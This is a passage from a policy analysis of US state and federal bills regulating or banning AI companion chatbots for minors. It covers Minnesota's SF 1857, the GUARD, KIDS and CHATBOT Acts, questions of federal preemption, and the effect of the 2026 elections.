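Arizona's HB 2311 got further, passing the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Like the other bills that Google supported, it would have regulated chatbots while still letting minors use them. The veto therefore shows that the milder approach TechNet recommends can also fail, but it is no evidence that governors object to bans in particular.

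California's SB 300, Padilla's follow-up to SB 243, passed the Senate 38–0 but never got a final Assembly vote. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records that Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file on August 30, one day before the deadline for passing bills. By then, the broader SB 1119 was about to pass.

South Dakota's SB 168 and Missouri's HB 1742, whose wording resembles parts of SF 1857, are not on the tracker, which lists only bills that have passed a chamber. It also omits Minnesota, even though the Senate passed the ban as part of the commerce omnibus, so it may have missed similar provisions elsewhere. Minnesota's Senate still seems to be one of very few chambers to have voted for a general ban on humanlike chatbots for minors.

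### The bills in Congress

Congress has come closer than most states to banning AI companions for minors. The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would ban them nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). A bipartisan group introduced a House version.

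The GUARD Act resembles SF 1857's companion ban and is tougher in some respects. It would require age verification for all AI chatbot users, K-12 Dive reports. Companies would face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to commit violence. General-purpose chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human, but minors could still use them.

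The unanimous committee vote makes it hard to call a ban on companion chatbots extreme. But a committee vote commits senators to less than a floor vote would, and the Senate does not appear to have held a floor vote since April. Support for the bill also doesn't extend to the part of SF 1857 that could exclude teenagers from ChatGPT.

The KIDS Act has advanced further, passing the House on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It combines 12 proposals on children's online safety and would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation. For chatbots, it would require parental controls and a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. These chatbot rules are roughly as strict as those in California's SB 243 and don't ban access.

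Senators of both parties oppose the House bill as too weak. Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal prefer a Senate bill that would give social media platforms a legal duty of care, requiring them to take steps to prevent specified harms to children. After the House vote, a Senate committee approved four proposals covering addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that this sets up a clash with the House package, which several senators have called "toothless."

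Two narrower chatbot bills have also passed committee in the Senate, according to Gluck and Fryc. The CHATBOT Act, from Texas Republican Ted Cruz, relies on parents to supervise their children's chatbot use. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to that approach in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, deals with young people's data and would also require chatbots to remind minors that they aren't talking to a human.

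Utah Republican John Curtis and California Democrat Adam Schiff proposed another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. The number of competing bills makes agreement harder. Nearly everyone involved wants to protect children from chatbots, but the House and Senate haven't agreed on how to do it. Bills that do not pass both chambers by January 3, 2027, will expire.

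### Whether federal law would override a ban

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can include an express preemption clause in a statute. Without one, a federal law can still override a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

An express preemption clause in a federal law can set a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which blocks them. If federal law required a reminder every three hours, Washington could keep its hourly reminders for minors under a floor but would have to accept three hours under a ceiling. A ban on access is stricter than any reminder requirement, so a floor would leave it in place and a ceiling on the same subject would probably remove it.

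When the KIDS Act left committee in March, only Republicans supported it, and Democrats complained that it would eliminate too many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that the committee's top Republican, Brett Guthrie, and top Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed to make the bill a minimum standard for states and added privacy protections. Pallone told the House that the new language was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws. The version the House passed would probably allow a Minnesota ban.

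The GUARD Act would overlap with Minnesota's companion ban, while Minnesota's broader chatbot ban would go further. In either case, a company could comply with both federal and state law by excluding minors, so whether the state ban survives would depend mainly on any preemption clause in the GUARD Act's final text.

The CHATBOT Act could be a bigger problem, even though it sounds milder. A company could comply with both laws by offering parental controls in 49 states and excluding minors in Minnesota. But if Congress decided that parents should choose whether their children use chatbots, a company could argue that Minnesota had obstructed that purpose by taking the choice away. Adding parental consent to the next Minnesota bill would weaken this argument.

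The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and tied some federal broadband money to states' AI policies. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a Minnesota ban would stay in force unless a court blocked it.

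Trump's order only partly protects state child-safety laws. It tells his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules but not lawful state protections for children. That exception doesn't expressly apply to the task force or the broadband money. The Justice Department could therefore sue Minnesota over a chatbot ban, though it would need a legal basis beyond the order, such as a claim that the ban violates the Constitution.

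The legislative framework that the White House released in March 2026 has a narrower exception. It recommends that Congress override burdensome state AI laws but let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. A state ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers photographs as well as AI images. SF 1857 applies only to AI, so it might not qualify. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, but a statute with that wording would threaten a Minnesota ban more than anything in the executive order does.

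| Federal measure | Latest status | Likely effect on a Minnesota ban |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Passed Senate Judiciary Committee, April 30, 2026 | Overlaps with the companion ban; the rest depends on any preemption clause |
| KIDS Act | Passed House, June 29, 2026 | Survives as a stricter state law |
| CHATBOT Act | Passed Senate committee | Open to challenge if Congress means parents to decide |
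| Youth AI Privacy Act | Passed Senate committee | Little, unless it has a broad preemption clause |
| Executive order | Signed December 2025 | Stays in force, but the Justice Department could sue |
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress, March 2026 | None now; could override the ban if enacted |

The November 2026 elections reduced that threat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Pallone and Cantwell are the senior Democrats on the House and Senate committees that handle most of these bills, so they are likely to lead those committees. Pallone negotiated the floor in the KIDS Act, and Cantwell opposed the House bill as too weak. Neither is likely to advance a law that prevents states from going further.

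Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A federal companion ban may have a better chance than most AI bills, given the unanimous vote for Hawley's bill. Congress would have to start again with a new bill in January, when Minnesota's legislators also return, so the state could well have to decide on a ban first.
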